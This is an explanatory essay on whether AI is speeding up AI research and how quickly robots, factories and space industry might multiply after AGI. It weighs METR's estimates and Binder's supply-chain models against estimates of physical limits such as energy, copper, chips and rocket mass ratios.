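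The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses, and is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. One possible reason for the gap is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later improvement.

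METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It roughly guesses that AI accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration. On that guess, if Anthropic's pace doubled, AI's help alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees in informal polls thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these answers little weight, partly because an individual's speedup can differ from the company's.

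METR researcher Kwa (2026) tried instead to infer the gain in researchers' output from how much code they produce. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone must have more than doubled what a researcher achieves, though others at METR disagree. In a simplified version of the reasoning, research depends equally on code and on everything else, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. If AI needs twice as many lines to do the same job, the extra code does only four times as much work, and output doubles. The estimate therefore depends on how useful a line of AI-written code is compared with a line written by a person.

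Outsiders cannot check much of METR's case, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of the findings but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He defended the redactions by saying the details could help other companies go faster. METR also has doubts, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

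The apparent acceleration also depends on models the public cannot use. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with only the released models, a single jump followed by the old rate of progress would fit the data reasonably well. Progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to AI researchers. Epoch AI found no acceleration on one of four measures of AI ability, while the other three began improving faster around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

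Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of how much AI has contributed to its progress. In October 2026, Decrypt reported the company's finding that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company attributed an unusually good score for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment. But in an interview that The News International covered in late November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains.

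Kavukcuoglu's remark came without measurements, so the October report is better evidence of the company's overall pace. AI could still be contributing a lot to steady progress, because ideas get harder to find and progress might have slowed without its help. Anthropic may also have gone further in reorganising its research around agents. In its research teams, agents worked 19 hours for every hour worked by a person.

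If METR is right, part of the feedback loop already exists at one leading company, but this does not show that the loop can sustain itself. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the review and has little confidence in that conclusion.

### Using this evidence to predict the effects of AGI

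Normal growth in 2026 is weak evidence against explosive growth after AGI, because Cunningham's calculation and Jones and Tonetti's model both allow for slow growth before an acceleration.

AGI would by definition remove some current obstacles. An AI that can do nearly all the work people do would meet Epoch AI's standard for employees on most tasks and would not mistake its own setup errors for discoveries. Managers would not need to read everything it wrote, just as they do not read everything from a trusted colleague. Evidence that today's AI produces poor work therefore helps us estimate when AGI will arrive, but does little to help us predict its effects.

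Evidence about organisations is more likely to carry over to AGI. Firms in the Census survey were slow to adopt tools that individuals started using at once, and a better model would not by itself change a firm's contracts, legal duties or approval procedures. The decline in junior hiring may also carry over. If employers respond to AGI by not replacing people who leave, mass automation could be well advanced before it showed up as layoffs or unemployment among experienced workers.

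These studies cover programmers, office workers and freelancers who work at computers, so none of them tests the claim that machines could multiply physical production. At best, they help predict what a cognitive-only AGI would do.

Programming could provide a much better test within a few years, because AI is close to doing many programming tasks unaided and few laws restrict its use there. If AI becomes as good as an experienced programmer and software companies still take a decade to reorganise, the case for slow diffusion will be much stronger, because hospitals and builders face more obstacles. If software companies reorganise within a year or two, delays in other industries will probably depend more on regulation and physical work than on habit.

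## How fast robots and factories could multiply

If AGI arrived without capable robots, people would still have to pour concrete, dig ore, pick fruit and lift patients out of bed. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that manufacturing, mining and construction account for about a quarter of the world's output and a quarter of its workers. Without robots that could do this work, the number of human workers would limit how fast industry could grow.

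MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AGI to remove that limit through an "industrial explosion", in which robots and factories make more robots and factories with little human labour. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) divides this into three stages. AI first directs human workers, then runs fully automated factories, and eventually builds things with molecular-scale machines.

### AI directing human workers

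The first stage needs no robots. An electrician could wear a phone with a camera while an AI watches through it and tells them which cable to connect next. The AI could also schedule deliveries and coordinate hundreds of crews. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold. They expect workers to become twice as productive, better management to triple output, and former office workers to double the manual workforce.

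The tripling is probably too high. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, examines the same gap between average and leading factories in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The best tenth of American plants produce at least 50 percent more than the average from the same inputs, but only about a third of the spread comes from things AGI could supply, such as better management. A third of 50 percent is about 17 percent, which would make the total gain less than fivefold. Faster work would also require more materials, since bricklayers working five times as fast would need five times as many bricks.

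### From AGI to capable robots

Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that AGI would also give us capable robots. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled machines since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through robot arms. Controlling these machines is a remote job, so an AGI that could do every remote job could control them too. If he is right, robots mainly lack a good enough controller.

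But a surgical robot is expensive and works in a clean, well-lit room, so it does not show that engineers can make a cheap hand that lasts for years on a building site. MacAskill and Moorhouse name cost as the other main barrier and expect mass production to lower it. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 percent each time total production has doubled. If robots followed the same curve, a $100,000 robot would cost about $2,500 once companies had made 100,000 times as many. That may be optimistic, because robots use motors, metal and batteries that other industries already mass-produce.

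Davidson and Hadshar expect physical work to change later and more slowly than office work. Developers can train AI on a huge number of documents, but recordings of physical work, such as fixing pipes, are scarce and expensive to collect. A company can also run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as training ends, whereas making millions of robots takes years.

### Robots in late 2026

Factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The number grew by 9 percent that year and has more than doubled in seven years. The federation expects annual installations to rise from about 600,000 in 2025 to 806,000 in 2029, which would be steady rather than explosive growth.

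Humanoid robots are much rarer, but their numbers are growing faster. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier (WAM, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026). Another research firm, IDC, counted nearly 25,000 (Koetsier, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, 2026). Companies disagree about which robots count as humanoids. The manufacturer Unitree objects to including its rival Agibot's wheeled models (El Diario Web, *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año*, 2026).

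Smart Analytics Global expects shipments of about 60,000 humanoid robots in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030, so annual shipments would double about every 16 months. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) cites the firm's revenue forecast of $1.6 billion for 2026, which implies an average price of about $27,000 per robot. Unitree's child-sized G1 costs around $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell its full-size Optimus for $20,000.

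Few of these robots do ordinary jobs. The research firm Counterpoint found that 34 percent of the humanoids shipped in early 2026 went into entertainment, 27 percent into research and collecting training data, and 19 percent into guiding visitors. Only 13 percent went into manufacturing and 5 percent into logistics. Smart Analytics Global classes more than 70 percent as industrial or commercial, possibly because it uses broader categories. *Humanoid robot production surges* (Wang, 2026) reports that companies made over 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but put only about 10 percent to practical use.

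Industrial arms reliably repeat precise, programmed movements. Newer robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers, but households still rely mostly on single-purpose robots such as vacuum cleaners. Although an assessment quoted by Fortune (2026) describes humanoids as expensive, their bodies are already cheap enough for fast expansion. However, the same assessment describes them as fragile and dependent on highly structured surroundings, and they cannot yet replace a builder or a carer.

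### Estimates based on robots and factories that repay their cost

One way to estimate how fast robots could multiply is to calculate how soon a robot would pay for itself. Davidson and Hadshar start with an American manual worker who earns $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and was twice as productive as the average person would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. MacAskill and Moorhouse get a similar answer, and Binder's cheaper robot, at $30,000, would take six weeks.

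Doubling the number of robots would take longer than that, because the extra robots need new factories. A robot's price today includes only a small share of its factory's cost, because the factory lasts for many years. If the factory lasts ten years but the number of robots doubles in one, the first year's robots have to cover about ten times as much of its cost. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise their estimate to one to two years, then lower it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price. All these calculations use today's wages. As robots multiplied, manual work would become cheaper, and each new robot would take longer to pay for itself unless robots became cheaper too.

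Another approach compares the value factories add with what they cost, without relying on wages. In 2022 American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that value took the form of new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar expect better management and round-the-clock work to reduce this to a year or less. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine factories that could double in two years if they made nothing else, but take two and a half because a quarter of their capacity goes to other goods.

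### An estimate covering the whole supply chain

Factories also depend on mines, power stations and one another. Binder accounts for this with input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from the others. In Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he calculates the fastest rate at which nearly 400 industries could grow together if machines did all the work.

With only one industry, the calculation is simple. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up *a* dollars of materials, requires *d* dollars to replace worn-out equipment, and needs *b* dollars of buildings and equipment to produce. If the industry reinvests everything that is left, it grows at a rate of

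g = (1 − a − d) / b

With *a* = 0.50, *d* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.75, the rate is 0.6 a year, and output doubles every 14 months. For many industries, *a*, *d* and *b* become the tables *A*, *D* and *B*, and *x* lists how much each industry produces:

(I − A − D) x = g B x

Here *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The solution also gives the mix of industries a fast-growing economy would need. Machinery would rise from 1 percent of output to 17 percent, and construction from 5 percent to 20 percent. Robot manufacturing would account for only 1.4 percent.

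The table shows how the doubling time lengthens as Binder adds costs and delays. Each row includes those above it.

| Included in the calculation | Doubling time at today's factory hours | Doubling time if factories run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free machine labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mines that need twice as much equipment | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
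| Construction and delivery delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Some output goes to consumers | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

In the slowest case, a doubling time of three years means growth of about 26 percent a year, slightly below the threshold for explosive growth. Binder repeated the calculation with free labour for 16 rich countries, including the United States, and found doubling times from 1.0 years in France to 1.8 in Germany. So the result does not depend on anything unusual about American industry.

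These figures assume no new technology except the machines that replace workers. In Part 3 of the series, Binder estimates that existing and older methods could shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months. Companies would no longer need offices, and they could build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. They could also return to methods from 1947, which used more labour but less machinery. This estimate is much less certain, partly because it assumes that AGI removes all regulatory delays.

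An Effective Altruism Forum user who shared Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder commented that the calculations show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. The calculations estimate what industry could do if its owners invested for maximum growth, not whether anyone would build the robots or be allowed to use them.

### The slow first years

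Even with perfect robots, today's economy could not immediately start doubling every year, because it has plenty of shops and houses but too few machine tools. Binder modelled the transition and found that electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

In the early years of an industrial explosion, investors would compete with everyone else for machinery and building workers. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, and thinks factories might even hire more people. A household could therefore find a new kitchen harder to afford.

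### From one million robots to ten billion

Ten billion robots would be more than one for every person alive. Reaching that number from one million would require 10,000-fold growth, or about 13.3 doublings (log₂ 10,000).

| Doubling time | Time from one million to ten billion robots |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.3 years |
| 1 year | 13 years |
| 3 years | 40 years |
| 7 years (roughly the recent rate for industrial robots) | 93 years |

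Companies would first have to make a million capable robots. Reaching that number from 60,000 takes about four more doublings.

The doubling time might also shrink as manufacturers gained experience. Based on other industries, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robots would become half as expensive to make after their number had doubled between one and five times, and that they would then multiply twice as fast. If the doubling time started at one year, reaching ten billion robots would take less than six years if it halved after every three doublings, and a little over eight if it halved after every five.

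Living things show that much faster copying is physically possible. Fruit flies can double in number within days and rats in about six weeks. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that duckweed, a small floating plant, can double its mass in less than 48 hours. But fruit flies eat food that other organisms have made, and plants can't make complex products such as computer chips. Organisms are therefore better evidence about what very advanced technology might achieve than about factories built soon after AGI.

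Davidson and Hadshar also extend their learning curves to 100 trillion robots, which they think 5 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power. By then, the doubling time would be a few days with the slowest learning they consider and less than a second with the fastest. Nobody could move the materials for trillions of robots in a second, so these curves must stop applying at some point, but we cannot tell when from past data.

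### Energy and land

Binder assumes that a robot's body uses about 1 kilowatt. On his figures, the computers that control it would use about 0.4 kilowatts more, so ten billion robots working continuously would need 14 terawatts, roughly four times the electricity the world generates today. In his model of the transition, electricity generation takes about six years to quadruple, so robots that doubled every three months would run short of power long before there were ten billion of them.

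Oil would also run out. Binder calculates that building an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. He answers that the economy could switch to solar or nuclear power, which would slow growth but not stop it. With factories running day and night, the doubling time rises from 0.9 years with fossil fuels to 1.4 with nuclear power and 1.5 with solar panels and batteries, before allowing for construction delays or consumption. These doubling times are longer than the table above implies, because its allowance for mining costs covers only part of the cost of the switch.

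The solar estimate includes only four hours of battery storage. One reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* objects that this is far too little for a reliable supply. Adding more batteries would slow growth further, although some factories could need fewer by running only when the sun shines.

Land is a looser limit. Ordinary solar panels in a sunny place could supply 14 terawatts from an area about the size of Germany, not counting the gaps between them. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the sunlight falling on less than 2 percent of the oceans or deserts could supply 100 times as much energy as people use now. This assumes that panels convert all the sunlight, but real panels convert only about a fifth, so they would need several times that area. There is still room for many doublings, but people own or care about much of the land.

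Waste heat would eventually limit nuclear power. If fusion plants produced half as much power as the sunlight that reaches Earth, their heat would warm the planet by tens of degrees.

### Minerals

Copper is one of the hardest metals to supply. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that enough solar panels for a hundredfold increase in energy use would need 20 billion tonnes of copper, about three times all known and expected deposits. But they say the Earth's crust contains 132 trillion tonnes, so extracting 0.015 percent of that copper would be enough.

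Most of that copper may be almost useless, though. Binder describes a "mineralogical barrier" at concentrations of around 0.1 percent. Above it, copper forms separate grains that miners can extract from crushed rock. In poorer rock, the atoms are locked inside other minerals, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. The average concentration in the crust is only about 0.006 percent.

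A better reply is to replace some of the copper with aluminium, which is far more plentiful and conducts electricity 61 percent as well. An aluminium wire has to be thicker to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much, and aluminium motors are only about 1.3 times as large. Expensive copper would also have little effect on growth in Binder's model. If mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed 20 times as much equipment, the economy's growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75 a year. The same increase for oil and gas would cut it to 0.23, so energy is the more serious constraint.

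Dysprosium, a metal that helps magnets in powerful motors withstand heat, might be a bigger obstacle to making robots. Miners have to extract 50 to 100 times as much of other rare metals to get it. They could produce more if the price rose, and engineers could use ordinary ferrite magnets instead, but those store only about a tenth as much energy.

### Chip plants and construction

Ten billion robots would also need a lot of computing power. Binder uses an estimate that matching a human brain takes 10^15 operations a second. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips can perform about 30 times that many, so the robots would need about 2.7 billion chips, 27 times the number that Cunningham expects to exist in 2030. If computing power kept doubling every ten months, as it has recently, closing that gap would take about four years. But the brain estimate could be a hundred times too high or too low,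 so getting enough chips might be a trivial part of the problem or the largest part.

Binder answers that chips and robots could cost far more without preventing fast growth. If robots cost ten times as much and needed ten times as much computing, the doubling time would rise only from 0.9 to 1.5 years. But his tables measure costs in dollars, so they don't reflect the fact that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Davidson and Hadshar concede that one slow-improving type of equipment could hold back all the rest.

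Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla finished its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. Binder finds that slow construction matters less than it seems, because builders do not need all the materials on the first day. If every building took four years to build, its materials would sit unused for about two years on average, and an economy whose factories ran day and night would still double about every 17 months.

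Construction delays matter much more when the doubling time is only a few months. Concrete has to harden, furnace linings have to cure, and a new chip plant has to run for a while before most of its chips work. AGI could plan around these delays and perhaps find better materials, but ordinary concrete would still take time to harden.

### Permits and experiments

A government could hold back an industrial explosion by refusing permits for power stations or mines. Davidson, Binder, and MacAskill and Moorhouse all reply that places that allowed construction would soon outgrow the rest, though this would happen only if those places could still import what they need.

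A slow permit does less damage than a refusal because a company could apply years before it needed a new factory, without committing any steel or concrete while it waited.

Experiments that take a fixed time could delay the robots themselves. For example, engineers might need to know whether a mechanical hand still works after two years of lifting bricks. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could use simulations, reanalyse old data and run many tests at once. Engineers can also wear a hand out faster by running it day and night. These methods would shorten development, though a simulation can miss a fault that nobody thought to include.

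Once robots could do industrial work, Binder's calculation would not depend on any further discoveries. It also would not depend on robots that could look after people, because factories can multiply without care robots. A care home might want years of safety trials before letting a robot lift residents, even if similar robots were already building most of the world's factories.

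## Whether and when space expansion would follow

If robots and factories could double every year or so on Earth, they might also be able to do so on the Moon, on Mercury or among the asteroids. But "space colonisation" can mean at least four things, and AGI would help with some of them much more than with others.

| Kind of expansion | What AGI could supply | What else it would need |
|---|---|---|
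| Industry in Earth orbit | Design work and demand for computing power | Cheap, frequent launches |
| Human settlements | Robots to build and repair habitats | Evidence that people can live and raise children there |
| Use of much of the Sun's energy | Labour for a self-replicating industry | Dozens of doublings and much of a planet's material |
| Probes to other stars | A mind small enough to travel | Enormous launchers and years of travel |

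Companies could fill Earth orbit with computers without anyone moving off the planet, and a small base on Mars would capture almost none of the Sun's energy. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with solar collectors. A Dyson swarm is a very large set of such collectors, each in its own orbit.

Some forecasts put the most ambitious of these projects very soon after AGI. Cotra has written that a large population of superhuman AIs would probably develop near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) points out that such forecasts rest on careful thought about how capable AI might become, but that hardly anyone has estimated how hard the spacecraft would be to build.

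Most of the available estimates come from exploratory engineering, which works out what known physics allows. Epoch AI gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. Epoch AI acknowledges that it chose a successful example, and even this calculation showed that spaceflight was possible but not when it would happen.

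### Rockets and data centres in orbit

Near-term plans depend mostly on Starship, SpaceX's giant rocket, which has a booster and an upper stage called the ship. SpaceX wants to recover and refly both. On its first orbital flight, on 28 September 2026, Starship released 26 internet satellites even though one of the ship's six engines had failed during ascent (Foust, 2026, *Starship (finally) reaches orbit*). On 14 November, another ship returned after about 22 hours in orbit, and the launch tower caught it in its mechanical arms. Engadget's *SpaceX successfully catches Starship after launch for the first time* (2026) reports that the booster from that flight exploded over the Gulf.

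SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, is aiming for full and rapid reuse of Starship in 2027. KERA News' *SpaceX's Starship launches on first orbital mission from Texas* (2026) reports that the company also plans dozens of launch pads in Louisiana, with flights from 2029. SpaceX has not yet refuelled a ship in orbit. It must do so before it can land astronauts on the Moon for NASA, according to The Vanguard USA's *SpaceX Catches Starship Upper Stage From Orbit on Flight 15* (2026).

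SpaceX's older rocket, Falcon 9, had a list price of about $70 million in 2024 and can carry about 17 tonnes if the booster returns, so a launch costs about $4,000 per kilogram. Starship should be much cheaper, but any price for a fully reusable version is still a projection. Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Logs Thirteenth Starship Launch, First Starlink V3 Test* (2026) says Starship holds four times as much as Falcon 9, and quotes analysts who expect 50 to 60 flights a year by the late 2020s. At that rate, Starship would carry roughly 4,000 tonnes into orbit each year.

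SpaceX also needs Starship for its planned data-centre satellites. In January 2026 it asked the US communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million of them, and called the project a first step towards a civilisation that can use the Sun's full power. If each satellite used 100 kilowatts, a million would use 100 gigawatts. That is a lot of power for computing, but it would have to double about 52 times to match the Sun's output.

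Data centres in orbit would have nearly constant sunlight and no neighbours to oppose their construction. The drawbacks are weight and heat. Satellites can lose heat only by radiating it away, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need about one square kilometre of two-sided radiators at room temperature, as well as about three square kilometres of solar panels.

At Musk's figure of 100 kilowatts per tonne for such satellites, one gigawatt would weigh 10,000 tonnes. Launching that much would take more than two years of the Starship flights that the analysts expect. At $4,000 per kilogram, the launches would cost $40 billion, comparable to the cost of building and equipping a data centre of that size on Earth. At $200 per kilogram, which Google researchers have suggested launch prices could reach by the mid-2030s, they would cost $2 billion, or about four years' electricity for the same data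 centre on the ground. Orbital data centres could therefore follow soon after AGI, or come before it, if launches become about twenty times cheaper.

### Factories on the Moon

Launching a million tonnes a year would take about 14,000 Starship flights, while the world makes nearly two billion tonnes of steel a year. Heavy industry in space would therefore have to use materials that are already there. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a NASA summer study, proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon that would mine the soil, make parts from it and assemble them into more factories.

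The mathematician John von Neumann found a way for a machine to copy itself. The machine first follows its instructions to build a second machine, then copies the instructions into it without needing to interpret them. The instructions therefore don't have to include a description of themselves, which would have to include another, and so on without end. Some people still thought this problem made self-copying impossible.

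In an example from *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 100-ton lunar plant that could not copy itself would need 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells. If the plant and its copies each made one copy a year, there would be 4,096 plants after 12 years, and together they could make the cells in about 18 months.

The hardest requirement is closure, the ability of a factory to make every part it needs. Computer chips are light, but making them requires some of the most complex equipment in the world. A lunar industry of a million tonnes that doubled every year and imported 1 percent of its new mass would need 10,000 tonnes from Earth in the first year. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, estimate that each tonne landed on the Moon requires four in low Earth orbit, so even this 1 percent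 would take nearly 600 Starship flights that year.

Metzger and colleagues propose starting lunar industry with a 7.7-tonne shipment rather than a complete factory. It includes excavators, chemical plants, 3D printers and three humanoid robots controlled by people on Earth. This equipment makes crude machines, perhaps comparable to those of the 1700s, which then make better ones. By the sixth generation, the industry can produce everything it needs, including chips. Reaching that point takes about 20 years and between 12 and 41 tonnes of equipment from Earth. The smaller amount leaves the Moon with 156 tonnes of machinery and 60 robots, while the larger could result in 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots.

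After that, they expect the industry to spread to the asteroids and triple its energy use every year, passing the United States within about 11 years. In their spreadsheet model, even the early stages depend heavily on a few numbers. They assume that each printer makes half a kilogram of parts an hour, but commercial printers at the time made only 0.10 to 0.15. At that speed, a generation could take ten years instead of two. If the solar panels worked 40 percent of the time instead of 70, the final industry would be less than a tenth as large.

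The launch costs in this plan are modest. At $4,000 per kilogram, putting enough in orbit to land 12 tonnes on the Moon would cost about $200 million. Metzger and colleagues leave out the cost of developing the technology and paying the people who control the robots. Metzger's later *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) puts the total, including a human outpost, at less than 30 percent of the civil space budgets of the countries behind the International Space Station, which governments could afford if they thought it important enough.

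AGI would help space expansion most by controlling distant machines. People can operate a robot on the Moon despite a delay of 2.5 seconds, but not one in the asteroid belt, where a reply may take most of an hour. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) therefore proposes sending astronauts to supervise the machines, since a fully robotic factory is beyond current technology. An AGI that could run robots would make the astronauts unnecessary, but it would still have to find out how long bearings last in lunar dust and how to make chips without Earth's suppliers.

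### How many doublings would reach the Sun's output

People use about 2 × 10^13 watts of power, and the Sun gives off about 4 × 10^26 watts, or 20 trillion times as much. Energy use would have to double about 44 times to match the Sun's output. The table shows how long that would take at different growth rates.

| Energy use reaches | Doublings from today | At one doubling a year | At 30% growth a year | At 3% growth a year |
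|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the sunlight that hits Earth | 6.4 | 6 years | 17 years | 150 years |
| All the sunlight that hits Earth | 13 | 13 years | 35 years | 310 years |
| 1% of the Sun's output | 38 | 38 years | 99 years | 880 years |
| All of the Sun's output | 44 | 44 years | 117 years | 1,040 years |

Even if energy use grew very fast, it would take decades to match the Sun's full output, and at roughly the recent growth rate it would take a thousand years. The first several doublings could happen on Earth, so even if industry doubled every year, the need for energy alone would give little reason to leave for several years.

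A small Dyson swarm would be much easier to build than a full one. In *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, Smith (2021) calculates that perfectly efficient collectors covering 13,500 square kilometres at Earth's distance from the Sun would receive as much power as the world used in 2019. Smith thinks a swarm of 5.5 billion satellites made on Mars could supply this much within 50 years of starting construction. A forecast that AGI will lead to a Dyson swarm could mean anything from a swarm this small to one 20 trillion times larger.

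### Dismantling Mercury

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) examine how easily a civilisation could spread through the universe, because the easier it is, the stranger it seems that we see no aliens. They assume that people will eventually be able to imitate anything nature does and to automate any task. They expect self-replicating machines and AI to become available in the next few millennia. If AGI arrived with capable robots, much of that wait would be over.

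Their swarm uses material from Mercury, which is close to the Sun and rich in metal. Half the planet's mass, spread over a sphere as wide as its orbit, would amount to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, or a layer half a millimetre thick if it were iron.

Construction starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. They power machines that dig up the planet and throw the material into space, where factories turn it into collectors. The collectors beam energy back to Mercury, which speeds up the digging. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight becomes useful energy and that a tenth of that goes into lifting material, which takes about 9 million joules per kilogram. They also assume that half of the material is usable and that turning it into working collectors takes five years.

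A rough calculation shows why the collector area grows so quickly. At Mercury's distance, a square kilometre receives about 9 gigawatts of sunlight. A third of that is 3 gigawatts, and a tenth of this can lift 33 kilograms a second. In five years that is 5 million tonnes, and the usable half makes about 670 square kilometres of new collectors. Six such rounds would be enough to surround the Sun. In Armstrong and Sandberg's more detailed simulation, the process takes 31 years, and most of the planet disappears in the last four.

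Lower efficiency makes surprisingly little difference to the timeline. If each round produced a tenth as many collectors, the rough calculation would give about 45 years instead of 30. Slow construction matters more. If turning the material into working collectors took 20 years, the project would last about a century.

The simulation tracks energy but not the number of machines. Going from one square kilometre to a full swarm takes about 55 doublings, so finishing in 31 years means doubling about every seven months. The diggers, launchers and factories would have to multiply just as fast. Binder's estimates of the doubling time for industry on Earth with today's methods were mostly between one and three years. At those rates, the swarm would take 55 to 165 years, even if working on Mercury were no harder than on Earth.

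Mining Mercury would almost certainly be harder, at least at first. Smith prefers Mars partly because Mercury is so difficult to reach. Mercury's surface reaches 449°C by day and falls to −170°C at night. Armstrong and Sandberg add that someone would have to find a way to cool the planet's core. They think a major government could start a small mine there with existing technology, but that none is likely to try because of the cost.

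### Launching probes and stopping them

Once the swarm exists, Armstrong and Sandberg use it to launch probes at other galaxies. Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that can land on an asteroid or planet and build whatever is needed, including more probes. They assume the replicator weighs 30 grams, with an upper limit of 500 tonnes taken from a 1980 design for an interstellar probe. They consider 30 grams reasonable because an acorn weighs about a gram and can grow into a tree that makes more acorns. But an acorn has soil, air and water to work with, and nobody knows how to build anything similar for an asteroid.

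A launcher near the Sun could supply the speed, but the probe must carry its own fuel for stopping. If *v* is its speed, *u* is the effective exhaust speed of its rocket and *c* is the speed of light, then the ratio of its mass before and after braking is

exp(artanh(*v*/*c*) / (*u*/*c*))

For a nuclear fission rocket, *u* is about 4 percent of the speed of light. Stopping from half the speed of light then requires a mass ratio of about a million, so a 30-gram replicator needs a 31-tonne rocket. The table gives Armstrong and Sandberg's rounded figures for three kinds of rocket. The last column shows how long a Dyson swarm would need to power all the launches.

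| Rocket for braking | Speed (% of light speed) | Mass at launch | Galaxies within reach | Energy from the swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

In the fusion case, the launches would take six hours of the swarm's energy, which gives the paper its title. With 500-tonne replicators, the same launches would take between 900 and 11,400 years of the swarm's energy.

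Armstrong and Sandberg think their weakest assumptions are those about rocket efficiency and dust. If the fission reaction turned half as much fuel into energy, the 31-tonne rocket would have to weigh about 300 times as much. At 99 percent of light speed, a dust grain weighing about a billionth of a gram could destroy a probe, so they would send 40 probes to each galaxy and expect at least one to arrive.

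A trip to the nearest star is far easier. Proxima Centauri is 4.24 light years away, so a probe would arrive in about 42 years at 10 percent of light speed or 8.5 years at 50 percent. News of its arrival would take another four years to reach Earth. Voyager 1, which is leaving the solar system at 17 kilometres a second, would need about 75,000 years to cover the same distance.

At 10 percent of light speed, the mass ratio for a fission rocket is only about 13. With a 50 percent efficient launcher, sending a 30-gram replicator would take about as much energy as a large power station produces in four days, and sending a 500-tonne replicator would take about ten years of the world's current energy use. A civilisation could therefore send a small interstellar probe long before it had a Dyson swarm.

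The launcher would be a much bigger problem. An electromagnetic gun that accelerated the probe at 10,000 times Earth's gravity would have to be 4.6 million kilometres long, 12 times the distance to the Moon, to bring it to 10 percent of light speed. For 50 percent, the gun would have to stretch almost from the Earth to the Sun. Lasers or particle beams could push a probe without such a long barrel, but nobody has built one close to the required scale. AGI might design these machines quickly, but launching a probe to another star within a few years of AGI would also require building them in that time.

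### People living away from Earth

AGI would do least to speed up human settlement. In *A City on Mars* (2023), the biologist Kelly Weinersmith and the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith argue that advocates of space settlement overestimate how much we know about living in space. Nobody has conceived or given birth to a child there. Astronauts lose bone and muscle in weightlessness, and nobody knows whether Mars's gravity, at 38 percent of Earth's, would be enough for a child to develop normally. Nobody has spent more than about three days on the surface of another world.

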